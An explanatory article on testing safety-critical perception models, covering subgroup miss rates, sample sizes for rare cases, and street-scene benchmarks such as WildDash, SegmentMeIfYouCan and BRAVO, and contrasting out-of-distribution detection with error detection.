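# Testing safety-critical perception models on out-of-distribution inputs and underrepresented subgroups

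## What perception tests measure and what an average hides

A perception model is a learned model that turns sensor data into labels, boxes or maps of what is present. The data may come from a camera, a lidar (which measures distances with laser light) or a medical scanner. In an automated vehicle, the output goes to the planner, the part of the driving system that chooses the vehicle's path. If the output omits a pedestrian, the planner may not brake for that person. Hospitals use similar models to detect disease in X-rays and other scans, and a wrong output can lead them to send a sick patient home.

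Engineers train a model to recognize pedestrians by collecting images, having people label the pedestrians in them, and adjusting the model until its output agrees with the labels. In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) explain that this makes testing difficult because a training set contains examples of pedestrians, but no set of rules captures the concept completely, so testers have no full specification to check the model against. Testers instead run the model on images that were not used in training, compare its output with human labels, and summarize the agreement in a score. That score is usually an average, which can be good even if the model fails dangerously often in fog or on children.

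### Labels, boxes and maps

Classification assigns a single label to a whole image. For a photograph of a street, the output might be "car", with a confidence of 0.94. Detection locates every object of the classes the model covers and outputs a list. One entry might be a pedestrian, with a confidence of 0.91, in a box 40 pixels wide and 110 high whose top left corner is at column 412, row 188. Lidar detectors give three-dimensional boxes with a heading. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel. Its output is a map the size of the image, with regions of road and pavement and perhaps a patch of "person" near the kerb. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (Huang, Berrio and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a map does not separate individuals of one class. Two children walking hand in hand, for example, form one patch.

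To score a detector, a tester first has to decide which of its boxes correspond to real objects. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. Two boxes of 2 square metres each that share 1 square metre have an IoU of 1/(2 + 2 − 1), or one third. Testers commonly require an IoU of at least 0.5, so they would record this pair as both a false alarm and a miss, even though the detector's box was in roughly the right place. Testers can choose other matching rules, and the same detector can have different miss rates under each. Hoss and colleagues cite two driving datasets, KITTI for an IoU limit of 50% and nuScenes for a limit of 2 metres between the centres.

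Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real object. Recall is the share of real objects that have a matching box, and the miss rate is one minus recall. If ten pedestrians are in view and the detector outputs nine boxes, eight of which match, precision is 8/9 (89%), recall is 80% and the miss rate is 20%.

These ratios depend on the confidence threshold below which the system discards a box. Raising the threshold removes false alarms but also some correct detections of people. Mean average precision (mAP), the usual single score for object detectors, averages over thresholds. For each class, the tester lowers the threshold step by step, plots precision against recall and takes the area under the curve; mAP is the mean of those areas over the classes. Some benchmarks also average over several IoU limits. But a vehicle on the road runs at one threshold, and mAP doesn't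 show the miss rate at that threshold.

The main score for segmentation is mean IoU, the average of the IoUs computed for each class over all pixels. Each class counts equally, however few pixels it covers. Suppose that road covers 99% of the pixels and people cover 1%, and that a useless model labels everything "road". Its pixel accuracy is 99%, but its mean IoU is only 49.5%, because its IoU is 99% for road and zero for people. Frequency-weighted IoU, which weights each class by its share of pixels, is 98%, so it also hides the failure on people.

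Mean IoU and mAP give every class equal weight, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. In a test set with 9,000 cars and 100 bicycles, the bicycle class determines half of a two-class mAP. Neither metric does this for subgroups within a class. Children and adults are both labelled "pedestrian", and every labelled person counts the same, so the more common group dominates the score.

### Two detectors and 200 children

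Take a test set of 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 200 are children, and two invented detectors.

| | Adults missed (of 9,800) | Children missed (of 200) | All missed (of 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 196 (2%) | 40 (20%) | 236 (2.36%) |
| Detector B | 245 (2.5%) | 5 (2.5%) | 250 (2.50%) |

Detector A has a lower overall miss rate than B and would rank first on any leaderboard sorted by that rate, but it misses children eight times as often. Its overall rate is lower because it misses 35 more children than B but 49 fewer adults.

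The remedy is to report a separate score for each slice, a part of the test set defined by an attribute, such as children, or children at night. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the slice where the model does worst. Measured as the share of pedestrians found, it is 80% for A and 97.5% for B, which reverses their ranking. The detector itself need not distinguish children from adults, but someone must have labeled the children in the test data, because results for a subgroup that nobody thought to label are counted only in the average.

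Detector A's overall miss rate of 2.36% applies only to one particular mix of adults and children, and a slightly larger share of children would erase its lead over Detector B. If children make up a share *w* of the pedestrians, A's miss rate is 2% + 18% × *w*, while B's stays at 2.5%. The two are equal when *w* is about 2.8%. Outside a school, where one pedestrian in five might be a child, A would miss 5.6% of all pedestrians.

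Public benchmarks are also limited as safety tests because, as Hoss and colleagues observe, their makers mostly want to rank algorithms and typically record a diverse set of road users rather than dangerous situations. A pedestrian falsely detected straight ahead counts the same as one falsely detected behind a fence. Safety-aware metrics address this by weighting each error by the danger it creates, but they cannot show how well a model detects children if the test set contains none.

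### Fog, a dog and a child

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one of a kind that the training data did not contain. Standard benchmarks contain few of them by design. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists the leading results at the time of the survey, including a mean IoU of 84.5% on the street-scene dataset Cityscapes and a mAP of about 63% on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. Both figures come from test images that researchers assume follow the same distribution as the training images, so they don't measure performance on other kinds of input.

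In a condition shift, familiar objects appear under new conditions. For example, a detector trained only on clear-weather images might be given an image of a pedestrian in fog. The ordinary metrics still apply because "pedestrian" is one of the model's classes. Testers therefore need images of known classes in fog, snow or darkness, with the usual labels, and they measure how far the score drops from its clear-weather level. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of the inputs changes while the relation between an input and its correct label stays the same.

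An unknown object belongs to no class that the model was trained on. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a model that uses the Cityscapes classes, which do not include dogs. Any class the model assigns to those pixels is wrong, and testing on more foggy pictures of cars would not reveal the error. The test data need objects from outside the class list, labeled as such. Per-class recall does not apply to these objects, but a tester can measure whether an OOD detector, a monitor that flags inputs on which the perception model should not be trusted, responds to the dog.

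An underrepresented subgroup is a kind of case that is present but rare in the training data, like the children in the example above. A model can be weak on such cases even when the weather is fine and the class is familiar, because it has had few examples to learn from. An ordinary test set also contains few examples that could reveal the weakness. Testing for it requires attribute labels, such as age, and many more cases than an ordinary day of recording supplies.

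These categories overlap. Ferreira and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that is trained in summer and then used on people in winter clothes. They classify this case, along with an overturned truck, under a separate category, "semantic shift". Winter coats are a new condition if the training set had none and an underrepresented subgroup if it had a few, but a tester who buys a finished model may be unable to find out which. In the same survey, they caution that some OOD inputs are harmless and some in-distribution inputs are dangerous. For example, a model may easily detect a car in an odd color but miss an ordinary pedestrian in daylight. It seems wiser to use the categories to decide what data to collect, and to judge the model by its errors on that data.

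### How many rare cases a test needs

A detector that finds all 200 children in a test may still have a true miss rate above zero. If that rate is *p* and the *n* cases are independent, the chance of no misses is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. This bound is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 200 children, the tester can therefore claim a miss rate below 1.5%, but nothing stronger. Claiming a rate below 0.1% requires 3,000 children without a miss. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 2.4% for 200 children.

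Medical statisticians know this as the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983), who stressed that observing no events does not prove there is no risk. Some engineering sources give much smaller numbers of tests. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites an argument that 14 runs may be enough to demonstrate 90% reliability with 90% confidence. The formula above, with 10% in place of 5%, gives 22 runs, so the figure of 14 must rest on some assumption beyond independent runs with equal chances of failure.

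By the same reasoning, detector B's five misses among 200 children are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 5%, and detector A's 40 misses with a rate as low as about 15%. The sample is large enough to show that A is worse than B at detecting children, but too small to show that B is good at it.

All of this assumes independent cases, but frames from the same video are usually correlated. Filming one child for 20 seconds at ten frames a second yields 200 frames. If the detector misses the child in one frame because of a dark coat, it will probably miss the child in the next, so the 200 frames are much closer to one case than to 200. Survey statisticians roughly correct for this by dividing *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of frames per recording and ρ is the correlation between them. With 200 frames from ten recordings and a correlation of 0.5, there are about 19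 effective cases, and the bound rises from 1.5% to about 16%.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, found that their test results depended on whether they counted frames or whole recordings. They trained ensembles of a lidar car detector on KITTI and nuScenes and rejected any detection on which the ensemble members disagreed too much or had too little confidence. They aimed to keep the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones, averaged over frames, within a limit. They chose the rejection threshold under one condition, such as near distance or clear weather, and tested whether the limit still held at far distance or in rain. When they counted frames, they could show that some thresholds broke the limit at far distance and in rain. When they counted whole recordings, which is necessary because frames are not independent,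 neither dataset had enough independent units to show that any limit was met or that any transfer failed.

Patel and Jung set a limit on false detections, and reducing false detections tends to increase misses. The thresholds that still met the limit under a different condition rejected most of the correct detections, each of which is a real car missing from the planner's input. A system can even meet such a limit by accepting almost nothing, so Patel and Jung report the share of correct detections kept alongside every success.

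Hoss and colleagues report a proposed target for whole vehicles of about one safety-critical failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting that figure at 95% confidence would take some 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years of driving by one car. Testers cannot wait that long for rare cases to turn up, so they look for them deliberately.

### Estimating a failure rate and finding faults

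A representative suite contains cases in the proportions in which they occur in use. Its failure rate estimates the failure rate on the road, with the uncertainty just described. An enriched suite includes more hard cases than occur in use, in order to find faults. Both have a place in safety work. Hoss and colleagues reviewed an early version of ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a broken part, and it mentioned both large-scale random recording and scenarios built by experts.

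Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, describe a procedure for enriching a test set. The tester picks a measure of data quality, such as how many combinations of weather, lighting and object size the test set covers, collects new images to fill the gaps, and runs the model on them. If performance drops, the new images have exposed weaknesses and are worth keeping. The tester can then repeat the steps with another measure. A coverage measure may call for absurd combinations (Sahu and Carlan mention sun with snow and a rainbow), so someone has to remove those that rarely occur. They tried the procedure on a stop-sign recognizer and on a model that segments railway tracks. Both models performed worse on the enlarged test set, which Sahu and Carlan count as success. Because the selection favored images on which the model fails, the new figure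 does not estimate how often it would fail in service, and the drop does not mean that either model became more dangerous.

Exposure, the share of real operation that each kind of case makes up, relates the results of the two kinds of suite. If the slices do not overlap and together cover all cases, the overall miss rate is the sum over slices of exposure times miss rate. Imagine an enriched suite with 1,000 adults and 1,000 children. Detector A misses 20 adults and 200 children, a raw miss rate of 11%, which does not represent any real street because half the people in the suite are children. With exposures of 98% and 2%, the weighted miss rate is 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 20% = 2.36%, the same as before, but the estimate for children now rests on five times as many children. To estimate the miss rate for the street outside the school, the tester applies that street's exposures to the same measured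 miss rates.

Patel and Jung cite two earlier methods for perception. One, by Salay and colleagues, splits a misperception rate over separate conditions. The other, CUBICS, weights performance in each situation by how often that situation is expected to occur. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) combines two datasets, one for the probability that perception misclassifies an obstacle and one for how often obstacles occur, each with its own confidence bound. Where obstacles are rarer, a perception system that misclassifies them more often can meet the same overall bound.

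The weighted estimate is reliable only if the tester knows the exposures and the cases in each slice are typical of that slice. Exposures are hard to measure for rare situations. If a tester filled the "children" slice with children that detector A had missed, no weighting could correct the estimate. The weighted result is still an average, in which children count for 2%, so testers should report the slice scores alongside it.

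In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how badly selecting inputs to find faults distorts an estimate. A test selection metric is a rule for choosing which unlabelled inputs people should label, since labels cost money. The study compared how well 15 such rules find errors, estimate accuracy on the whole test set, and pick examples for retraining. It covered 13 models and 1,640 combinations of setting, rule and suite size, with suites of 50 to 200 inputs. Besides the original test data, it used five kinds of shift, including corrupted inputs, data from later years and changed class proportions.

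Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) was the best rule for finding faults in classification models. It compares the model's internal activations for a new input with those for training examples, and favors inputs close to the border between two classes. In suites that averaged 125 inputs, it found an average of 105 errors. But accuracy estimates from the same suites were off by 73 percentage points, the worst result of all 15 rules. Random selection gave the best estimates, off by about 2 points, and even the rules designed for estimation did not beat it on average. On a mixture of clean and corrupted handwritten digits, DSA found 115 errors and random selection about 14, but the DSA suite would have put the model's accuracy at about 6% when it was actually 92%. The ranking of the rules changed little from one kind of shift to another.

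In a modest-sized study, Zhang and colleagues worked with handwritten digits, film reviews, Android apps and a steering-angle task, but tested no object detector. Their exact numbers will not apply to pedestrian detection, but the mechanism should, because any method that selects inputs likely to cause errors produces a sample with an inflated error rate.

Random selection has its own weakness, which an error measured on overall accuracy does not reveal. A random suite of 200 from the example's 10,000 pedestrians would contain about four children. Detector A would most likely miss one of them or none, so the tester would see no cause for alarm. Drawing 200 children at random from all recorded children, and 200 adults in the same way, avoids both weaknesses. Weighting the two results by exposure then gives the overall rate. However, somebody must first find the children in the recordings.

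## Street-scene test sets for bad conditions and unknown objects

Three public test suites provide difficult street scenes that ordinary recordings lack. WildDash (2018) tests models on familiar objects in bad conditions such as glare and darkness. SegmentMeIfYouCan (2021) tests them on unknown objects, and the BRAVO Challenge (2024) covers both and combines the results into one ranking. All three score semantic segmentation and build on the classes of Cityscapes, a set of German and Swiss street scenes that many researchers use to train models.

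### Listing hazards with guide words

A tester listing difficult scenes will readily think of fog and darkness but may never think of the dashboard's reflection in the windscreen. Chemical engineers have a systematic method for listing hazards, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They divide a plant into parts, list each part's parameters, such as pressure, and combine every parameter with fixed guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For each combination, they ask what it could mean and what harm it could do.

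*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to computer vision. Instead of a plant, it analyzed the path of information from the scene to the algorithm, divided into seven locations: light sources, the medium that light crosses, single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics, its electronics and the algorithm itself. These locations have 52 parameters in total. There are 17 guide words, seven of them standard and ten for space and time, such as "close" and "faster".

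The combination "light source, intensity, more" describes a light that is stronger than expected and overexposes objects. "Electronics, exposure, less" describes a short exposure that loses detail. "Optics, aperture, where else" describes reflections between the lenses that can project the outline of the aperture into the image, where an algorithm may mistake it for an object. The experts needed a year to work through all 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. Some had no meaning and others had several, and the final list has 947 entries.

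Zendel and colleagues then used the list to check three datasets for stereo vision, the task of computing distance from two cameras. Of the 947 entries, 289 were relevant to that task. The annotators found 76 of them in KITTI, the driving dataset, and 57 and 34 in the two indoor datasets, so even the best dataset covered only about a quarter of the relevant hazards. When six stereo algorithms were tested on the three datasets, the error rate inside the areas marked as hazards was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the rate for the whole image, while boxes of the same size in random places had roughly the average rate.

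KITTI gave the most erratic results because its reference distances come from a laser scanner, which reflective, transparent or very dark surfaces also disturb. This problem affects many driving datasets. Reference values existed for 46% of all pixels but only 37% of those in the marked areas. A test set that takes its labels from a second sensor can therefore unintentionally lose some of its hardest material.

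### WildDash and the impact of a hazard

Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2018) built a new test set, *WildDash*, from the list. They dropped most hazards that involve time, because their task uses single images, and grouped the rest into ten clusters: blur, road coverage, lens distortion, the car's own hood, occlusion, overexposure, underexposure, particles such as fog or rain, unusual variants of a class, and a dirty or reflecting windscreen. One cluster per hazard would have been more informative, but some hazards are too rare to fill a cluster, and a blurred picture doesn't show whether the camera moved or was out of focus.

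The images come from YouTube dashcam videos that their owners had either released under an open license or given permission to use. A video qualified if the camera faced forward and the footage included at least one hazard, with some frames before and after it. The team picked about 1,800 frames, aiming for a mix of countries, seasons and road types, and rated each frame "none", "low" or "high" for each of the ten hazards. "High" means the hazard clearly affects large parts of the image or changes how people or vehicles look. They chose 70 of these frames for a public validation set and 141 for a benchmark whose labels are kept secret.

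For each hazard, the tester computes the mean IoU separately for the three severity groups. The impact of the hazard is then

impact = 1 − min(low, high) / max(none, low),

where each word stands for the mean IoU of that group. The "low" images appear on both sides because they are borderline cases. (The formula printed in the paper has "none" and "high" the wrong way round, but the impacts reported there fit this version.) For overexposure the calculation is 1 − 17.0/32.2 = 0.47, which means that the hazard cuts the score almost in half. The table gives five of the ten hazards for the best of three models that Zendel and colleagues trained.

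| Hazard | Mean IoU, none (%) | Low (%) | High (%) | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 32.2 | 23.5 | 17.0 | 0.47 |
| Underexposure | 31.5 | 31.0 | 20.8 | 0.34 |
| Own hood in view | 32.9 | 27.8 | 22.4 | 0.32 |
| Blur | 31.0 | 28.6 | 32.8 | 0.08 |
| Particles | 30.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 | 0.03 |

The small impacts in this table mean little. The formula can never give a negative number, because the "low" score is at least as large as the numerator and at most as large as the denominator, so chance differences between the groups can appear only as harm. Blur has an impact of 0.08 even though the model did best on the most heavily blurred images. With 141 images, the groups for one hazard will also differ in other ways, such as how many tunnels they contain (the model's mean IoU was 19.6% in tunnels and 31.3% in cities). Fog could still be harmful despite the impact of 0.03 for particles,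 because that cluster mixes fog and heavy rain with light snowfall. Zendel and colleagues planned to split it.

The differences between training sets are much larger. A network trained on Cityscapes reached a mean IoU of 63.8% on Cityscapes and 15.4% on the WildDash benchmark. The same network trained on a similar number of images from Mapillary Vistas, a more varied collection of street photographs, reached 27.4% on WildDash. Using about six times as many Mapillary images raised that only to 29.8%, so variety in the training data helped these networks far more than quantity.

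WildDash also has 15 negative test cases, images on which a segmentation model should fail and signal that it has failed. Five are altered street scenes, including one upside down and one with inverted colors. Five show noise or almost nothing, such as a white wall. The other five are outside the task: an aquarium, an anthill, an indoor group photo, a sky and a road scene made of toys. Labeling the upside-down road "road" is not a mistake, so the benchmark accepts either a legitimate label or "invalid". The Cityscapes model scored 7.2% on these cases and the larger Mapillary model 27.4%. The larger model's confidence was markedly lower on altered and out-of-scope images, which suggests that a system could use low confidence to suppress its output on such images. *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Zendel, 2022) describes a successor, WildDash 2, which keeps the negative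 tests and adds a public leaderboard.

### What counts as an unknown object

A driving system is more likely to meet one strange object in an otherwise normal street than a completely unfamiliar scene. Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) built two test sets for that situation in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*. The task, called anomaly segmentation, is to mark the pixels of the strange object.

RoadAnomaly21 consists of 100 web images with 26 types of anomaly, such as animals and unusual vehicles, which can appear anywhere in the image. Annotators check whether each thing in an image fits one of the 19 classes on which Cityscapes scores models. They label anything that fits, even a car in a strange color, as "not anomaly" and anything that clearly fits none of the classes as "anomaly". They mark ambiguous regions and uninteresting background, such as mountains or street lights, as "void" regions, which don't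 count toward the score.

This rule is hard to apply at the borders of a class, for example when a vehicle is somewhere between a car and a van. The second set, RoadObstacle21, avoids this problem because its labels don't depend on an object's class. The drivable surface is "not obstacle", anything it encloses is "obstacle", and everything off the road is void. These labels suit tests of braking systems, which must detect an object in their lane whether or not its class is on a list. The set's 327 photographs show 31 types of object lying on the road ahead, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps.

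Chan and colleagues built their test set partly to provide consistent labels. An older test set, LostAndFound, labels children and bicycles as anomalies, although the Cityscapes training images contain both. A model that correctly recognizes a child as a person would therefore lose points. Chan and colleagues had at least three people review every image, and they keep the labels secret, so teams have to submit predictions to a server.

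### Scoring a detector of unknown pixels

An anomaly method scores every pixel, and a threshold on that score divides the pixels into flagged and unflagged. Three common measures describe how well the scores separate anomalous from ordinary pixels without fixing the threshold in advance. In an invented example, an image has 100 anomalous pixels and 10,000 ordinary ones, and the method outputs only three score levels.

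| Score | Anomalous pixels | Ordinary pixels |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 20 |
| Medium | 35 | 380 |
| Low | 5 | 9,600 |

With the threshold at "high", recall is 60%, the false positive rate (the share of ordinary pixels flagged) is 20/10,000 = 0.2%, and precision is 60/80 = 75%. At "medium", recall rises to 95%, but the false positive rate rises to 4% and precision falls to 95/495, or 19%.

The false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) is therefore 4%, and lower is better. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen anomalous pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, with ties counting half. Here it is 96.6%, while random guessing gives 50%. Average precision, which mAP averages over classes, is the sum of the precision at each threshold weighted by the recall gained there. Here it is 0.60 × 75% + 0.35 × 19% + 0.05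 × 1%, or about 52%.

The same detector thus scores 96.6% on AUROC and 52% on average precision. AUROC is high because 400 false alarms among 10,000 ordinary pixels barely lower it, even though they far outnumber the 95 correct detections. If the image had 100,000 ordinary pixels and the same share of them fell at each score level, AUROC and FPR95 would not change, but average precision would drop to about 15%. Chan and colleagues chose average precision as their main pixel measure because it emphasizes the rare class. However, this makes scores from different datasets hard to compare. Guessing would score about 14% on RoadAnomaly21, where anomalies are large, and about 0.3% on RoadObstacle21.

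All three measures count pixels, so a cow in the foreground can outweigh a dozen distant obstacles. Chan and colleagues therefore also score connected regions, which they call components. For each true region, they take all predicted regions that touch it and compute an adjusted IoU, called sIoU, that does not penalize a prediction for also covering a neighboring obstacle. A car that has to stop for two boxes does not need to tell them apart. Suppose two obstacles of 100 pixels each lie close together, and a single predicted region of 204 pixels covers both plus the gap. The ordinary IoU with each obstacle is 100/204, or 49%. sIoU leaves the other obstacle's pixels out of the union, which gives 100/104, or 96%.

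A true region counts as found if its sIoU exceeds a threshold, and a predicted region counts as a false alarm if too small a share of it is anomalous. The F1 score is 2TP/(2TP + FN + FP), where TP, FN and FP are the numbers of regions found, missed and falsely reported. Chan and colleagues average it over eleven thresholds from 0.25 to 0.75.

On RoadObstacle21, pixel and region scores lead to different conclusions about the methods of 2021. SynBoost and road inpainting both use a network to reconstruct the expected scene, then look for differences from the real image. SynBoost had much higher average precision (70.3% against 52.6%), but their mean F1 scores were almost equal (40.4% and 40.2%). At the loosest limit, road inpainting missed 79 of the 388 obstacles and SynBoost missed 133, but road inpainting raised 580 false alarms against SynBoost's 352. Maximized entropy, which led on both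 main measures, also trains the network on images of other objects so that its predictions for them are uncertain. It had an average precision of 85.1% and only 151 false alarms, but it missed 136 obstacles, or 35%, against 20% for road inpainting. Somebody choosing a method for emergency braking might reasonably prefer road inpainting despite its lower rank. The counts of missed obstacles and false alarms are for one threshold per method, which the benchmark sets by pixel F1 and not by the number of missed obstacles.

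A method's ranking still varies by metric. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) reports that its method, ContMAV, ranked first on the SegmentMeIfYouCan leaderboard for FPR95, mean F1 and the precision of its regions, but fourth for average precision and sixth for sIoU.

Chan and colleagues warn against treating their benchmark as a safety guarantee, because it doesn't come close to covering every possible anomaly. They also excluded 85 images with night scenes and extreme weather from their experiments because the conditions differed too much from the rest, so the experiments don't test how well models detect unknown objects in those conditions. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduced ComsAmy to fill this gap with a benchmark that combines varied weather, scenes and anomalies.

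### BRAVO: one ranking for three abilities

The BRAVO Challenge puts familiar and unknown objects into the same competition. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, describe its first edition, which drew nearly 100 submissions. In track 1, teams could train only on Cityscapes. In track 2 they could combine up to seven street-scene datasets, including WildDash 2 and two synthetic ones. Both tracks used the same six test subsets:

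- real scenes in fog, night, rain and snow from a dataset called ACDC;
- real scenes with unknown objects from SegmentMeIfYouCan;
- 500 Cityscapes images with synthetic raindrops on the lens;
- 308 with synthetic light flares;
- 329 in which random backgrounds replace the road and pavement;
- 656 with synthetic objects from 26 unknown classes.

Teams submit a class and a confidence for every pixel, and the organizers compute two scores from these. The semantic score covers pixels of known classes. It includes mean IoU and the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is right on 70% of the pixels to which it gives 90% confidence, those pixels contribute a gap of 20 points. The semantic score also includes four measures, among them AUROC and FPR95, that test whether correctly labelled pixels have higher confidence than wrongly labelled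 ones. The OOD score uses AUROC, FPR95 and average precision to test whether pixels of unknown objects have lower confidence than the rest.

The BRAVO index, which decides the ranking, is the harmonic mean of the semantic and OOD scores. For scores *a* and *b* it is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which stays close to the lower of the two. The entry PhyFea scored 66.3 on semantic, second among the four teams in track 1, but 22.5 on OOD. The ordinary average of these scores is 44.4, but PhyFea's index is 33.6, lower than those of all three baseline models.

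A team from Eindhoven University of Technology won track 1 with an index of 77.9, from scores of 69.8 and 88.1. The runner-up had 61.2. The winners started with DINOv2, a large network pretrained on a vast collection of unlabeled images to extract general visual features. They added a single linear layer to turn those features into classes and fine-tuned the whole model on Cityscapes. They used the probability of the most likely class as the confidence score, with no separate OOD detector. The same method had been among the weaker ones in the 2021 tests on RoadAnomaly21, with an average precision of 28.0%.

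The underlying network had changed. When the Eindhoven team replaced the smallest DINOv2 with a network of the same type trained on a smaller, labeled image set, average precision for unknown objects fell from 58.9% to 30.0%. Track 1 limits the street scenes used for training to Cityscapes, but DINOv2's earlier training images may well have included many cows and sleighs. Such objects are "unknown" in the sense that they are not on the class list, but the network may already have learned features for them.

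The winning entry in track 2, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Objecteye, also used a large pretrained network, InternImage. After segmentation, the entry grouped the features of known classes into clusters and lowered the confidence of pixels far from any cluster. The clustering raised the index by only half a point, and the final score was 62.6.

Vu and colleagues were surprised that training on more datasets didn't improve results. The gap between 77.9 and 62.6 is weak evidence for this, since the Eindhoven team did not appear in track 2. It is fairer to compare PixOOD with the same decoder across tracks, where it scored 59.4 in track 1 and 60.8 in track 2. The extra data made little difference there, whereas varied data improved WildDash's early baselines. Large-scale pretraining may already supply much of the variety that street datasets used to add.

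These scores date from 2024. The UNCV workshop's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025) reopened its server on May 1, 2025 and added a third track for models trained on synthetic images, so later entries may have passed 77.9. Other work from 2025, which covers a much larger set of models, suggests that general progress in segmentation is not enough to make models robust to bad conditions.

### Can synthetic corruptions replace real bad weather?

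Photographs of real fog are expensive to collect and label, but a program can cheaply add artificial fog to images that are already labeled. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) uses this method in 6,139 evaluations, which test 76 segmentation models on four datasets and 61 object detectors on two. The evaluations cover deliberate attacks as well as corruptions such as noise, blur, snow, fog, low contrast and image compression.

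The summary measure for corruptions is the model's lowest mean IoU (or mAP for detectors) under any one corruption at a fixed severity. A model with 45% in fog, 40% in blur and 12% in snow gets 12%. Like worst-group accuracy for subgroups, this prevents a good result in fog from hiding a bad one in snow. Scores on ordinary images have risen over the years, but worst-case scores have not risen as much. Segmentation models with a transformer backbone, a feature extractor that relates all parts of an image to one another, did better than those with older convolutional backbones. InternImage was among the best, but its score still dropped significantly under corruption.

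According to *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, synthetic corruptions can serve as a proxy for real shifts. The paper compares them with real conditions only for segmentation, using ACDC's adverse-weather scenes. It tests detectors only on synthetic corruptions, so it provides no direct evidence that the claim holds for pedestrian detectors.

BRAVO offers an independent check because its organizers computed how strongly scores on each pair of subsets correlate across submissions. Scores with synthetic raindrops had a correlation of 0.80 with scores in real rain, where 1 would be perfect. That is good support for using synthetic images to choose between models. But the raindrop scores correlated even more strongly with scores in real fog, at 0.88, so they seem to measure general robustness rather than the effect of rain. The correlation was lowest for night scenes, at 0.64. Scores on synthetic and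 real unknown objects had a correlation of 0.69.

A high correlation between synthetic and real scores also doesn't show how much worse models perform in real conditions. Two models can rank in the same order in artificial and real fog while both miss twice as many people in real fog. A safety argument needs the miss rate itself, and measuring it still requires labeled images of real fog. Scores in synthetic weather on familiar streets also barely predict performance on unknown objects. Across BRAVO's submissions, scores with synthetic raindrops and scores on SegmentMeIfYouCan had a correlation of only 0.08.

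### Unknown inputs and actual errors

A system could use an OOD detector as a safety monitor, braking or handing over control whenever the detector raises an alarm. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that scoring a monitor on how well it detects unknown objects tests the wrong thing, because a monitor should reject wrong outputs, whether or not the input resembles the training data. Ferreira and colleagues' examples of a car in an odd color and an ordinary pedestrian in daylight show the difference. An ideal OOD detector would reject the car even though the model recognizes it, which reduces availability, and would accept the image in which the model misses the pedestrian.

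They add that nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. In one of their examples, brightening the images cut a classifier's accuracy by about 13%, but the classifier still got more than 80% right. Whether those images are OOD is subjective, but anyone with the labels can check whether an output is wrong.

To measure how OOD detection differs from error detection, Guérin and colleagues tested two networks on each of three collections of small images. They paired each collection with nine OOD sets, giving 54 scenarios in total: three sets had new classes, three had changed conditions such as blur, and three had deliberate attacks. Because they knew the origin of every image, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count how many of the network's errors it caught. Even with new classes, where an OOD detector should do best, it missed more than 7% of the errors in most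 scenarios. With changed conditions and attacks, it missed more errors and also rejected many correct outputs. Six real monitors ranked differently on OOD detection than on error detection.

The 7% probably understates the problem on a road, because that figure depends on how common unknown inputs are in the test. Suppose a network gets 5% of familiar images wrong and every unknown one. In a test with 10,000 images of each kind, it makes 500 errors on familiar images and 10,000 on unknown ones. A perfect OOD detector catches the 10,000, or 95% of all errors. If the test has only 100 unknown images and the same 10,000 familiar ones, the network makes 600 errors and the detector catches 100, or 17%.

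BRAVO's results support the same conclusion for street scenes. The OOD and semantic scores of its submissions were uncorrelated (−0.05). The Eindhoven team's version of DINOv2 with a more elaborate decoder, Mask2Former, was their best model at telling unknown objects from known ones, with an AUROC of 98.8%. But it was the worst of their DINOv2 models at telling its own correct pixels from its wrong ones, at 87.9%. The version with the linear layer, which won the track, scored 97.7% and 91.4% respectively.

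There is still a good case for OOD detectors. A test set with no unknown objects can't show whether an error monitor would catch the errors they cause, such as a missed dog on the road. Chan and colleagues point out that networks tend to be overconfident about objects they have never seen, so a monitor that relies on low confidence may miss these errors. When an object belongs to none of the model's classes, rejecting the output is always right because no correct output exists. Guérin and colleagues concede much of this and recommend including OOD inputs in tests of error detection, although such tests rarely include them.

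An OOD detector is also useful because a measured miss rate is valid only for inputs like those in the test. The detector can flag inputs that differ from the test data, for which the miss rate may not hold. This helps even if the detector catches few of the errors already counted in that rate. SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system with a published safety case, includes an OOD detector for a similar purpose.

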